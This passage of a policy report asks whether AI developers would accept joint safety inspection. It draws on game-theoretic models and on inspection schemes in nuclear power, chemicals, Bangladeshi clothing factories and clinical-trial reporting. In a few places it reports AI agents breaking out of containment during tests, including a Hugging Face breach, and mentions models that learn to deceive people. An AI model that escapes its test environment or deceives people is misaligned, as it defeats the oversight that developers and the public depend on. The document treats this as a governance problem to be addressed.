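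| Factor | Change in the example | Threshold, originally 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each is more confident that the other will join | Still 0.5, but q is more likely to exceed it |
| Shared upside | Joining together is worth 6 instead of 4 | 0.4 |
| Low exposure | Joining alone costs 2 instead of 4 | 0.33 |
| Low advantage | Staying out while the other joins costs 2 instead of 0 | 0.4 |
| Shared downside | If both stay out, each loses 2 instead of 0 | 0.33 |

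Customers, courts and regulators can change several of these factors at once. For example, if customers pay less for unsafe products, a company gains less by cutting corners while its rivals are careful, and all the companies lose if none is careful. Close competition makes cooperation harder because even a short delay could let a rival overtake the leader.

When a company shows that it trusts a rival, it gives the rival a reason to trust it back, so trust can build on itself. Suspicion can grow in the same way. The quarrel over OpenAI's alleged misuse of Claude could therefore have damaged later talks more than the commercial stakes alone would suggest.

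Companies can also lower one another's exposure by making promises. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 commitment that if a careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A careful project in the lead that believed this promise could take time for tests without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

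One developer's accident could bring strict laws or public hostility for all of them, as in the nuclear and chemical industries, but this is a less reliable reason to join when there are many developers. If there are only two, either can join and so avoid the outcome in which both stay out. If there are nine, one that joins does little to prevent an accident at the others and may still suffer the consequences. It has a strong reason to want the others to accept tests, but not necessarily to accept them first.

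The five factors come from reasoning about payoffs, not from a study of companies that did or did not cooperate. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that real cooperation comes in degrees, and that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival has kept a vague agreement. A testing scheme with precise terms would help them tell, because members could see who had let the evaluators in.

### Could shared tests make a race more dangerous?

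*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows mathematically that more information does not always make an AI race safer. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team whose capability minus safety level is highest wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

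Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, all of them choose the same level of safety. Cutting it slightly raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit cut, and winning instead of a rival is worth e times the level of safety. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but this added risk matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, which gives

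safety = μ/(en)

or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the probability of disaster when μ = 1, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that know only their own capability take more risks when they are weak, because they are unlikely to win otherwise. If every team also knows the others' capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Capability tests might therefore intensify a race by showing developers how close their rivals are. This is a reason to let rivals see one another's results on safeguards but not on unreleased capabilities.

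The model is not a strong argument against joint testing, though. AI developers sell their systems and publish test scores, so their rivals already have a good idea of how capable they are. The teams in the model also cannot check one another's precautions, whereas joint testing would let developers do so. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that better coordination could let teams agree on more safety than each would choose alone.

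The model also assumes a single race with a single winner. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development might have no finish line, and that companies that enter a market later sometimes do better because they learn from the first entrant's mistakes. In either case, a company would lose less by delaying for testing than the model implies.

### Why silence can pay

The private benefits of joining depend partly on what people think of an organisation that publishes no results. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed the theory that people should take silence as a sign of bad results.

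Suppose five developers take a safety test and receive marks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Customers know that all five took the test but not who got which mark. Each developer can publish its own mark at no cost, and cannot lie about it. If all of them stay silent, customers assume that each has the average mark of 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish. The average among the silent ones is now 2, so the developer with 3 publishes. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes too. Only the developer with 1 stays silent, and customers can infer its mark from its silence.

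If people reasoned like this, good developers would publish their results without being required to, and bad ones could not hide theirs by staying silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the idea in a laboratory game in which one participant could reveal private information to another, who then had to act. Participants with good news revealed it, while those with bad news tended to withhold it.

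Withholding information was often sensible. The participants who held it were right, on average, about how the others would respond, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence without repeated feedback. A VoxEU column on this research concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

The game was much simpler than the market for AI models, and a government or large insurer may be more sceptical than the participants were. But ordinary users are unlikely to get the feedback that would teach them to be sceptical. Most people who use an unsafe model will never see it fail badly, and they may never hear about it if the model helps somebody else commit a crime.

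The theory also holds only if customers know that a developer has taken a test. A developer that has never been tested has no bad result to hide, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that failed in private. A joint scheme can remove some of this doubt by publishing a list of its members and their test dates. If customers became so suspicious of developers missing from the list that Cedar would lose 2 points by staying untested, its threshold would fall from 1 to 0.75.

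### Zuckerberg's case for acting alone

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Mark Zuckerberg (2026) responded on X that people will not want AI agents that disobey them, so a company that neglects safety will fall behind. He wrote that companies also face significant liability if their models cause harm. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking its rivals to do the same.

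Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown but supported outside testing. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes him describing the use of independent evaluators as "industry best practice". He wrote that Meta's AI division already used them in several areas and that other companies could "just do this too". Jensen Huang of Nvidia took a similar view of safety. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*, Huang thought companies should pause if they found a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

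In the threshold model, Zuckerberg's claim means that the private benefits of safety exceed the direct cost and the competitive loss combined, so rivals' decisions don't matter. With the numbers used above, Cedar's private benefits would have to exceed 10, five times their original value. His claim could also be true if there were little or no competitive loss. For example, if customers strongly preferred a tested agent, the first developer to accept tests would take business from the others.

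This is plausible for faults that customers themselves notice and suffer from. If an agent keeps booking the wrong flights or deleting files, its owner will complain and switch to another. The drug industry offers some support too. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that these companies bear more of the cost of failures. But they attribute this to regulation and self-regulation as well as to liability and market forces.

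The argument is weaker where other people bear the harm. A criminal who asks an agent to break into a company's network wants it to obey, so making agents more obedient to their users would not protect the company. Customers also could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach by refusing to buy the agents, because the breach happened during a test.

Liability might fill this gap, but only up to what a company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. An owner who cared only about money would not spend $200 million to remove the danger. Askell and colleagues make the same point about catastrophic failures and add that it may be hard to hold any one company responsible for diffuse harms, such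 as a loss of trust in online information.

Meta's own history shows that liability can be a strong incentive but a slow one. Reuters journalist Chris Thomas reports that, weeks before Zuckerberg's post, the company had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle US state lawsuits over claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. Any board would take a bill of that size seriously, but it came after years of alleged harm. If a developer's model caused a catastrophe, a lawsuit might come too late for the developer to change course.

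Meta's delay of Muse is evidence that a company can slow down without a pact, though it is hard to know how much Meta gave up. A developer would be less willing to wait if it expected a rival to take the market in the meantime. Delaying one product also does not commit Meta to delaying the next.

Zuckerberg wrote that Meta uses evaluators because they help it produce better work. A company that hires evaluators for that reason needs no promise from its rivals, because hiring them is worthwhile even if rivals don't. But it will probably hire them where it expects to benefit and avoid tests that might delay a valuable product, so those tests need a joint commitment.

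Zuckerberg made a stronger argument when he called for a larger and more diverse group of evaluators. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, describes this as a tacit criticism of Anthropic, which others have accused of favouring evaluators with close links to it. Mathur notes that Zuckerberg had also argued in August for spreading the power of advanced AI instead of concentrating it in a few companies, institutions or governments. Another developer might reasonably refuse to join the planned standards authority because it could give its three founders influence over everyone else's tests.

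Some critics distrust Zuckerberg himself. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, contrasts Zuckerberg's record at Facebook with Altman's and Amodei's long-standing public worries about runaway AI. That record may make other developers less confident that Meta would be careful without supervision, though it doesn't show that his argument is wrong. In the model, doubts about Meta's care lower q and raise h, which makes Meta's rivals less willing to accept tests that Meta has not accepted.

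Meta signed the White House Accord two weeks after Zuckerberg's post, but he may not have changed his mind. Six companies signed together, so each had less fear of being alone and more to lose by refusing.

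## When have competing organisations in other industries accepted shared inspection?

A company can suffer for its competitors' mistakes as well as its own. After accidents in the nuclear, chemical and clothing industries, the public and politicians blamed each industry as a whole, and competing companies responded with joint safety schemes. American nuclear operators let a common body inspect their plants. Chemical manufacturers adopted a common code but at first judged for themselves whether they followed it. Clothing brands split between two schemes, the Accord and the Alliance, and only the Accord could take them to arbitration.

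| | Nuclear power (US) | Chemicals (US) | Clothing: the Accord | Clothing: the Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Rana Plaza collapse, 2013 | Rana Plaza collapse, 2013 |
| Who joined | Every operator of a nuclear plant | About 130 of 1,500 companies by 1990, many of them large | Over 190 companies, mostly European | About 30 companies, mostly North American |
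| Who stayed out | Nobody | Most small companies | Most importers to the US | Most importers to the US |
| What inspectors saw | The plant, its records and its staff at work | Nothing at first | Suppliers' buildings, wiring and fire safety | Suppliers' buildings, wiring and fire safety |
| What followed failure | A poor rating seen by other chief executives, dearer insurance, possible action by the regulator | Offers of help | A published repair plan; possible loss of orders for the factory and arbitration for the brand | A repair plan; possible loss of orders for the factory |
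| Did safety improve? | Probably, but regulation tightened too | Fewer accidents, but no faster cuts in pollution | Factories fixed nearly 90% of the hazards first found | 428 factories finished their main repairs |

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident badly damaged trust in nuclear power. A presidential commission urged the industry to set safety standards and have compliance independently checked. By the end of the year, nuclear power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

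*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain why INPO became powerful. Another serious accident anywhere could have led the government to close plants everywhere, so even the most careful company depended on the least careful one. Companies could not move their reactors to another country or quickly turn them to another use. Rees describes appalling safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident and a dramatic improvement afterwards.

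INPO's inspectors visit each plant about every two years. Their teams include staff on loan from other plants, who watch operators at work, read maintenance records and interview employees. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It gives the company a detailed report but publishes neither the report nor the rating. Confidentiality makes it easier for employees to be frank about mistakes, but it also prevents the public from checking whether INPO has been too lenient.

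At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the heads of all the companies how each plant had scored. These were the people whose opinion mattered most to a chief executive. They understood the scores, knew one another and could lose billions of dollars if one of them was negligent. A public ranking would have reached more people, but few of them could have told a serious fault from a trivial one.

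Insurance also gives nuclear operators a financial reason to accept shared inspection. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own, requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. A federal law also makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident, even at another company's plant, causes more damage than the plant operator's own insurance covers.

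The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can take its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, use Rees's phrase for the NRC, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO has twice revealed its findings to the NRC, which closed a plant in one of the cases. INPO can therefore keep most results confidential and still threaten a company that ignores them.

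The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed that threat. In December 1984, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by TMIA, a campaign group. The next year, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sharply criticised senior management at the company, and its two top executives soon left.

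INPO had therefore noticed the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but its private criticism had not reversed it. The company's leaders did not respond to embarrassment in front of other executives. INPO's opinion of the company's leaders carried much more weight once the NRC had closed the plant.

The regulator, the NRC, also had faults. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* (1996), by POGO, a group that investigates government failures, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had yet to make, across at least 62 plants. The NRC had declared some of the underlying issues resolved as early as 1978. If the count is right, the NRC was better at punishing a scandal than at getting every plant to finish its safety improvements, and INPO had not got them finished either.

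Safety improved. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per American reactor around 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

Investor-owned utilities and public bodies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority all joined INPO. Any operator, public or private, would have found it hard to explain to the NRC, its insurer and its neighbours why it alone refused inspection. The nuclear industry therefore shows that enough outside pressure can outweigh any difference between companies and public bodies in their willingness to join, but this also makes it a poor place to look for such differences.

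The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) spread the idea abroad in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Its members include state enterprises and private companies from almost every country with nuclear power. No world regulator backs WANO, and its inspections were voluntary at first. The owner of the Fukushima plant belonged to WANO when a tsunami caused three meltdowns there in 2011. WANO then widened its inspections to cover emergency preparedness and parts of plant design, and required one at least every four years. Operators under very different governments agreed to join, but they accepted stricter terms only after another disaster.

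### Chemical companies assess themselves

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that investors also marked down the shares of other chemical companies. King and Lenox report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

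Lenox argues that companies cooperate because of this confusion. If the public could identify the worst polluters, each company would gain by cleaning up alone. When the public cannot, protesters may target a company because it is large and famous, so even a clean company needs its competitors to clean up too. Jennifer Nash similarly found that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that people see as untrustworthy, unable to control themselves or inherently unsafe.

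Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the industry adopted its code, Responsible Care. The code seems to have protected companies' reputations, but that doesn't mean it made their plants safer, since a trade association can improve public opinion without changing what companies do.

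The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but set no limits on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

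King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions reports that the US government requires, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. They also asked business students which companies they recognised.

Large companies, well-known companies and companies that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to join, because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But dirtier companies were also more likely to join. The study's coefficients imply that an average company had about a 3% chance of being a member in 1990. The chance was about 5% if its plants were one standard deviation dirtier than similar plants, and 9% if it worked in a line of business that was one standard deviation dirtier than average.

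Members then reduced their emissions, compared with those of similar plants, more slowly than non-members did, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. Economists call these two problems *adverse selection*, in which a scheme attracts the least desirable members, and *moral hazard*, in which members relax once they have its protection.

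The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that they were dirtier. When King and Lenox used a stricter method to remove lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement between members' plants and similar plants was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that Responsible Care had failed to speed up improvement than that it had slowed improvement down. The whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the decade, and one explanation they offer is that Responsible Care drew public attention to companies that had not joined.

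Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried to separate the effect of joining from the effect of which companies choose to join. They studied about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. However, in a companion study of about 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2005, they found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%, or three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants.

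Self-interest could explain the difference. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, injures its staff and stops production, while pollution mostly harms other people, so managers have more reason to copy a safety practice they hear about at a Responsible Care meeting than a way to cut pollution. Zuckerberg's claim that companies have their own reasons to be careful may also be right about some dangers and wrong about others. Both estimates are reliable only if the source of pressure to join that the researchers used had no other effect on pollution or accidents, which is difficult to prove.

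The power to expel members may also affect who joins. Lenox reports that he and Nash compared four trade associations' schemes across a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one scheme, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The schemes that avoided attracting dirty companies had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four schemes are too few to establish that expulsion affected which companies joined, but the result fits what happened with Responsible Care.

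The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the association answered criticism of the code that year by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with compulsory third-party verification. The association later required outside auditors to certify members' entire management systems. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his work with Lenox for directly helping to improve the scheme.

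Certification made it harder for a chief executive to sign a false assessment, but it did not add limits on pollution. An auditor can confirm that a company has a working system for reducing waste without requiring it to reduce waste by any particular amount. The studies of Responsible Care's effects mostly used data from before certification, so they cannot show whether certification helped.

Responsible Care also varied between countries. *Voluntary Codes* notes that many national chemical associations did not make it a condition of membership, and considers Canada's version more rigorous than some others. An international company could therefore truthfully claim to support Responsible Care while facing quite different demands in different places. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), an Australian study, also found that the scheme had collective action problems.

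### Clothing brands choose between two promises

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing 1,129 people. Workers at the garment factories inside had warned managers that the building seemed unsafe, but were told to come in anyway. *Firm Participation in Voluntary Regulatory Initiatives* (Ahlquist and Mosley, 2021) notes that inspections paid for by Western brands already had a poor reputation. Auditors had visited another Bangladeshi factory, Tazreen Fashion, only weeks before a fire there killed at least 117 people in 2012.

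Before the Rana Plaza disaster, campaigners had drafted a legally binding safety agreement, but most brands saw no need to accept it. Only two companies had signed, the American company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo. After the disaster, more than 190 companies from 20 countries signed a version of it, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Ashwin, Kabeer and Schüßler (2020) put the number at over 220.

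Two global union federations signed the Accord alongside the brands. The brands promised to name their suppliers, pay for inspections through membership fees, and set prices that left suppliers enough money for repairs. They also agreed to keep buying from their existing suppliers for at least two years, so that a factory would not lose its customers just because inspectors had found a fault. Unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises.

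In 2016, the unions used this power to bring claims against two brands for failing to get hazards repaired. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2 million for repairs and $300,000 to a fund for workers. The settlement kept the brands' names secret. A brand that ignored the Accord could therefore lose a lot of money but still avoid public embarrassment, much as a nuclear operator can with INPO.

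A smaller group, including Walmart, Gap and Target, created the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. It too inspected factories, monitored repairs and trained workers, but it gave unions no power to enforce its terms and did not stop brands from pushing down suppliers' prices. It published its inspection reports only later. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* (2019) argues that a safety programme can work only if it legally binds brands and gives workers' representatives a share in decisions. The consortium was not a neutral source, because it had helped to set up the Accord.

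To find out who had signed, Ahlquist and Mosley used American customs records to identify 1,356 businesses that imported clothing from Bangladesh. The Accord covered 24 of them and the Alliance covered 29. Only Fruit of the Loom was covered by both.

| Characteristic | The Accord | The Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Large importer from Bangladesh, compared with a small one | About twice as likely to sign | More than three times as likely |
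| Publicly traded, compared with privately held | About three times as likely | About fifteen times as likely |
| Brand or retailer, compared with other importers | More likely | More likely |
| Headquarters in the United States, compared with elsewhere | 85% less likely | No clear difference |

The first three rows fit the idea that companies join to protect their reputations. Shoppers can boycott a brand but have probably never heard of a wholesaler, and shareholders can sell when a company is in the news for a disaster. The figures for publicly traded companies are imprecise because so few companies signed. If the difference between the schemes is real, shareholders may have encouraged companies to do something visible but made them wary of a promise with open-ended legal costs. OpenAI and Anthropic might face similar pressures after listing their shares.

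American companies complained that the Accord exposed them to too much legal liability. Ahlquist and Mosley also point to differences in national business culture, since many European companies are used to giving unions a role in decisions and face stricter laws at home. Customs records cannot separate these explanations. Unlike the Alliance, the Accord was legally binding and gave unions power, so a company could have chosen the Alliance because it feared lawsuits, disliked unions or both.

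The signatories accounted for only about 17% of the clothing that Ahlquist and Mosley tracked, 4% under the Accord and 13% under the Alliance. This is probably an underestimate, because some importers hide their names in customs filings. Many factories supply several brands, so a company that had signed neither could buy from a factory that its competitors had paid to inspect. It got some of the benefit without paying, which gave it less reason to sign.

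By 2018, the Accord had inspected more than 2,000 factories and found over 150,000 hazards. Factories had fixed nearly 90% of those found in the first inspections. The Alliance carried out over 900 inspections, and 428 of its factories had completed the most important repairs on their lists by the end of that year. These figures do not show which scheme worked better, because the Accord's repair figure is a share of hazards, the Alliance's is a number of factories, and a factory that has fixed 90% of its hazards may still lack something as important as a fire escape.

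Both schemes missed some factories. *Center for Business and Human Rights Respond* (NYU Stern) points out that suppliers often pass work to other factories without telling the brand. Brands' strict bans on this practice encouraged suppliers to hide it, and inspectors could not visit factories they didn't know about. The schemes also did not address pay. BIGD's *Ten Years After Rana Plaza* (2023) found that Bangladeshi garment workers still earned some of the lowest wages in the world, and attributed this to restrictions on labour organisation.

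Neither scheme lasted in its original form. A Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord to stop work in 2018, though a higher court suspended the order, and a local body took over the Accord's inspections in 2020. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and some of its former members then set up a locally managed successor, Nirapon. Brands could use their buying power to bypass a weak regulator, but they still needed the government's permission to operate in Bangladesh.

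### Which conditions hold for AI?

Comparing three industries is not enough to establish which condition matters most, because the nuclear operators had nearly all of the advantages and the chemical companies had few. But the comparison suggests where a joint scheme for AI would be strong or weak.

The Hugging Face breach resembled Three Mile Island more than Bhopal or Rana Plaza, because it caused alarm without killing anyone. Three Mile Island was enough to make the nuclear industry act because people could imagine the same accident at any plant. Several AI developers have since admitted that their agents escaped from tests too, which makes it harder to treat the breach as OpenAI's problem alone. Still, a developer with a good reputation for safety may prefer to stand apart from its competitors. Joint tests that let customers tell careful developers from careless ones would weaken the shared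 reputation that brought the developers together, but would also give the careful ones their own reason to stay.

Rivalry is much stronger in AI than it was in nuclear power. In 1979, most American utilities sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories, so a utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a neighbour. An AI developer that delays a model might lose customers to a rival. Clothing brands compete just as directly, and many joined the Accord, but its inspectors could not stop a brand from launching its next collection. AI developers should therefore find it easier to accept inspections of routine precautions, such as how they contain agents during tests, than tests that can block a release. INPO survived after many American states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, so a scheme that starts while competition is weak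 may last after it intensifies.

Nuclear operators could inspect one another because they had few secrets to protect. They had bought their reactors from the same few manufacturers and did not profit from keeping knowledge from one another. AI developers' methods are among their most valuable assets, and Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR, which sells no competing product. The Accord's engineers faced less resistance because they could examine a factory's columns and wiring without seeing a brand's designs. An AI evaluator could likewise check a developer's security or incident reports without learning how it trains models. But investigating why a model had learned to deceive people would be much harder without seeing how it was trained.

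Engineers knew how much weight a concrete column should bear, so the Accord's inspectors could tell a factory owner exactly what to fix. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for judging whether a model might escape human control. Until they do, the planned AI standards authority could write rules about procedures, as Responsible Care did, but a developer could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

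It would also be hard to tell whether such a scheme was failing. King and Lenox could assess Responsible Care only because American law required thousands of plants to report their emissions, including plants outside the scheme. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No public record lists every AI developer's safety incidents in a comparable way, so if an AI scheme attracted the worst developers and did nothing to improve them, researchers might not be able to prove it.

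The small number of frontier developers is an advantage. Responsible Care had about 160 members by 1996, and the Accord had more, while nine developers include most of the best-known names in frontier AI. In a small group, everyone can see who has stayed out, and one member may care enough about the result to bear more than its share of the cost. But the nine are based in several countries, so no single government can press them all to join. A worldwide scheme might therefore look more like WANO than INPO, with broad membership and weaker terms.

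AI developers have no known equivalent of the nuclear industry's shared insurance. If they insured one another, each would have a financial reason to care about its competitors' precautions, and the insurer could charge a developer more after a bad inspection. Premiums would be hard to set because insurers have little experience of serious AI accidents, and the worst accidents could cost more than all the developers could pay together. A mutual insurer could start by covering smaller losses, such as the cost of repairing systems that an AI agent had broken into.

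The last condition is that somebody can punish a member for failing. Competitors are badly placed to do this. Antitrust law limits how far they can act together against another company, and Lenox notes that a member can avoid punishment by leaving a voluntary scheme. Pitofsky, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, warns in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that competitors can use self-regulation to damage a rival they fear they cannot beat in the market. But he also thought that rigid readings of the law should not block well-intended schemes. Amodei's proposed antitrust exemption would have to let developers agree on safety tests without letting the largest shut out newcomers.

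King and Lenox conclude that punishment may have to come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. The NRC fills this role for nuclear operators and can shut their plants down. The US institute that tests AI models has never had comparable power over developers. Until Congress passes one of the bills before it, a strong regulator remains mostly a prospect for AI developers. Chemical companies also faced the threat of stricter laws when they created Responsible Care, but members did not clean up faster than non-members.

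The Bangladesh Accord shows that a contract can partly replace a regulator. The government had failed to keep factories safe, so the Accord gave unions the right to take foreign brands to arbitration. Unions suited this role because they represented the people in danger and already had staff and lawyers, as well as members inside some factories. The people whom an unsafe AI model might harm have no such organisation. A binding agreement between AI developers would need some other party with the knowledge, money and independence to bring a claim, perhaps an insurer, a large customer or a public prosecutor.

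## Are nonprofits and public bodies more willing to be checked than companies?

Every American nuclear operator accepted inspection, so comparing them cannot show whether companies or public bodies are more willing to be checked. Medical research offers a better comparison. Drug companies, universities, hospitals and government agencies all test treatments on patients, and European and American rules require them to publish many of the results.

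The *sponsor* of a clinical trial is the organisation responsible for it. Sponsors covered by the rules must post a summary of the results on a public register, including any serious side effects, so that doctors and other researchers can check whether the treatment is safe and works. Because the law requires this, reporting rates measure compliance rather than willingness to join a voluntary scheme. A sponsor that ignores a compulsory check seems unlikely to volunteer for one, but a sponsor that complies may do so only because it has to.

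In the two largest studies, universities and public agencies reported less often than companies. This is the opposite of what would be expected if a public mission or the ban on distributing profit made organisations more open.

### European drug trials

The European Commission told sponsors to post drug trial results on the EU's register within 12 months of completion. Software delays pushed the final deadline for older trials back to 21 December 2016. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) examined the register as of January 2018 and identified 7,274 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for about half of them.

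Companies had posted results for 68.1% of their trials, compared with 11.0% for non-commercial sponsors. Most of the top-ranked sponsors were large drug companies, some with almost perfect records, and universities had the lowest rates.

Companies often run more trials than universities, and sponsors with many trials reported more often. Goldacre and his team therefore adjusted for the number of trials a sponsor ran, along with features such as the trial's phase and whether the disease was rare. After adjustment, the odds that a company had posted a result (the chance that it had, divided by the chance that it had not) were 23 times those of a non-commercial sponsor. The unadjusted figures imply a ratio of about 17, so the size of companies' research programmes does not seem to explain the gap.

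The true reporting rate for sponsors as a whole was probably lower. Sponsors had given no completion date for 29.4% of the trials listed as finished, so nobody could tell when the results were due. They had posted results for only about a fifth of those trials.

### The American law

Congress passed a similar law in 2007, but sponsors disagreed about which trials it covered until a clearer rule took effect in January 2017. The rule allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, to fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined all 4,209 trials due under the rule by September 2019. The table compares its results with the European ones, using the University of Oxford's (2020) breakdown by sponsor.

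| | EU register, 2018 | US register, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentages count | Results posted at any time | Results submitted within one year |
| All sponsors | 49.5% | 40.9% |
| Companies | 68.1% | 50% |
| Universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors | 11.0% | 34% |
| US government | No separate figure | 31% |
| Sponsors with the most trials | 77.9% | 66% |
| Sponsors with the fewest trials | 18.4% | 21% |
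| Adjusted odds for companies, compared with non-commercial sponsors | 23 times as high | 3 times as high |

Companies reported results more often than non-commercial sponsors in both places, but the gap was much smaller in the United States. When DeVito and colleagues also counted late results, companies' odds of reporting were only 1.6 times those of non-commercial sponsors. Experience mattered more than legal form, as the odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most trials as for those with the fewest.

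US government agencies had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, even though the US government made the rule. But they had only 194 trials due to report, and their rate was close to that of other non-commercial sponsors. Those other sponsors include both private nonprofits and state universities, so the study cannot show whether nonprofits comply more than public bodies do.

Companies did worse on one measure: once a trial was overdue, they were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. Universities may often miss deadlines through disorganisation and catch up later, while a company that usually reports on time may have a reason for the exceptions, such as a disappointing result or an abandoned product. The study did not examine why trials went unreported.

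*Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* (2026) found a similar gap, with results posted for 48% of completed trials led by companies and 4% of the rest, but it did not adjust for size.

### Staff, penalties or indifference?

A sponsor may fail to report trial results because it is unwilling or because it is not organised to do so. If a system for tracking deadlines and preparing results costs $100,000 a year, a company with 200 trials pays $500 per trial, while a university with five pays $20,000. The university could therefore comply less than the company even if it is just as willing to report.

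Surveys support part of this explanation. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (2025) found that 81.5% of American academic centres with more than 1,000 trial records had an electronic system for managing registration and reporting, compared with 27.9% of those with fewer than 100. Research centres in a national funding programme typically had 0.6 of a full-time employee for this work, and other centres had 0.23. A professor at a small centre could therefore have little help with registering and reporting a trial.

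But the size of a research programme cannot explain why companies reported more often than non-commercial sponsors with similar numbers of trials. Central control may explain some of the difference. Goldacre and colleagues point out that a university is legally responsible for its trials but often leaves reporting to the researcher who led each one. By the time the European rule applied to old trials, some of those researchers had moved or retired. A drug company is more likely to have a department that deals with regulators.

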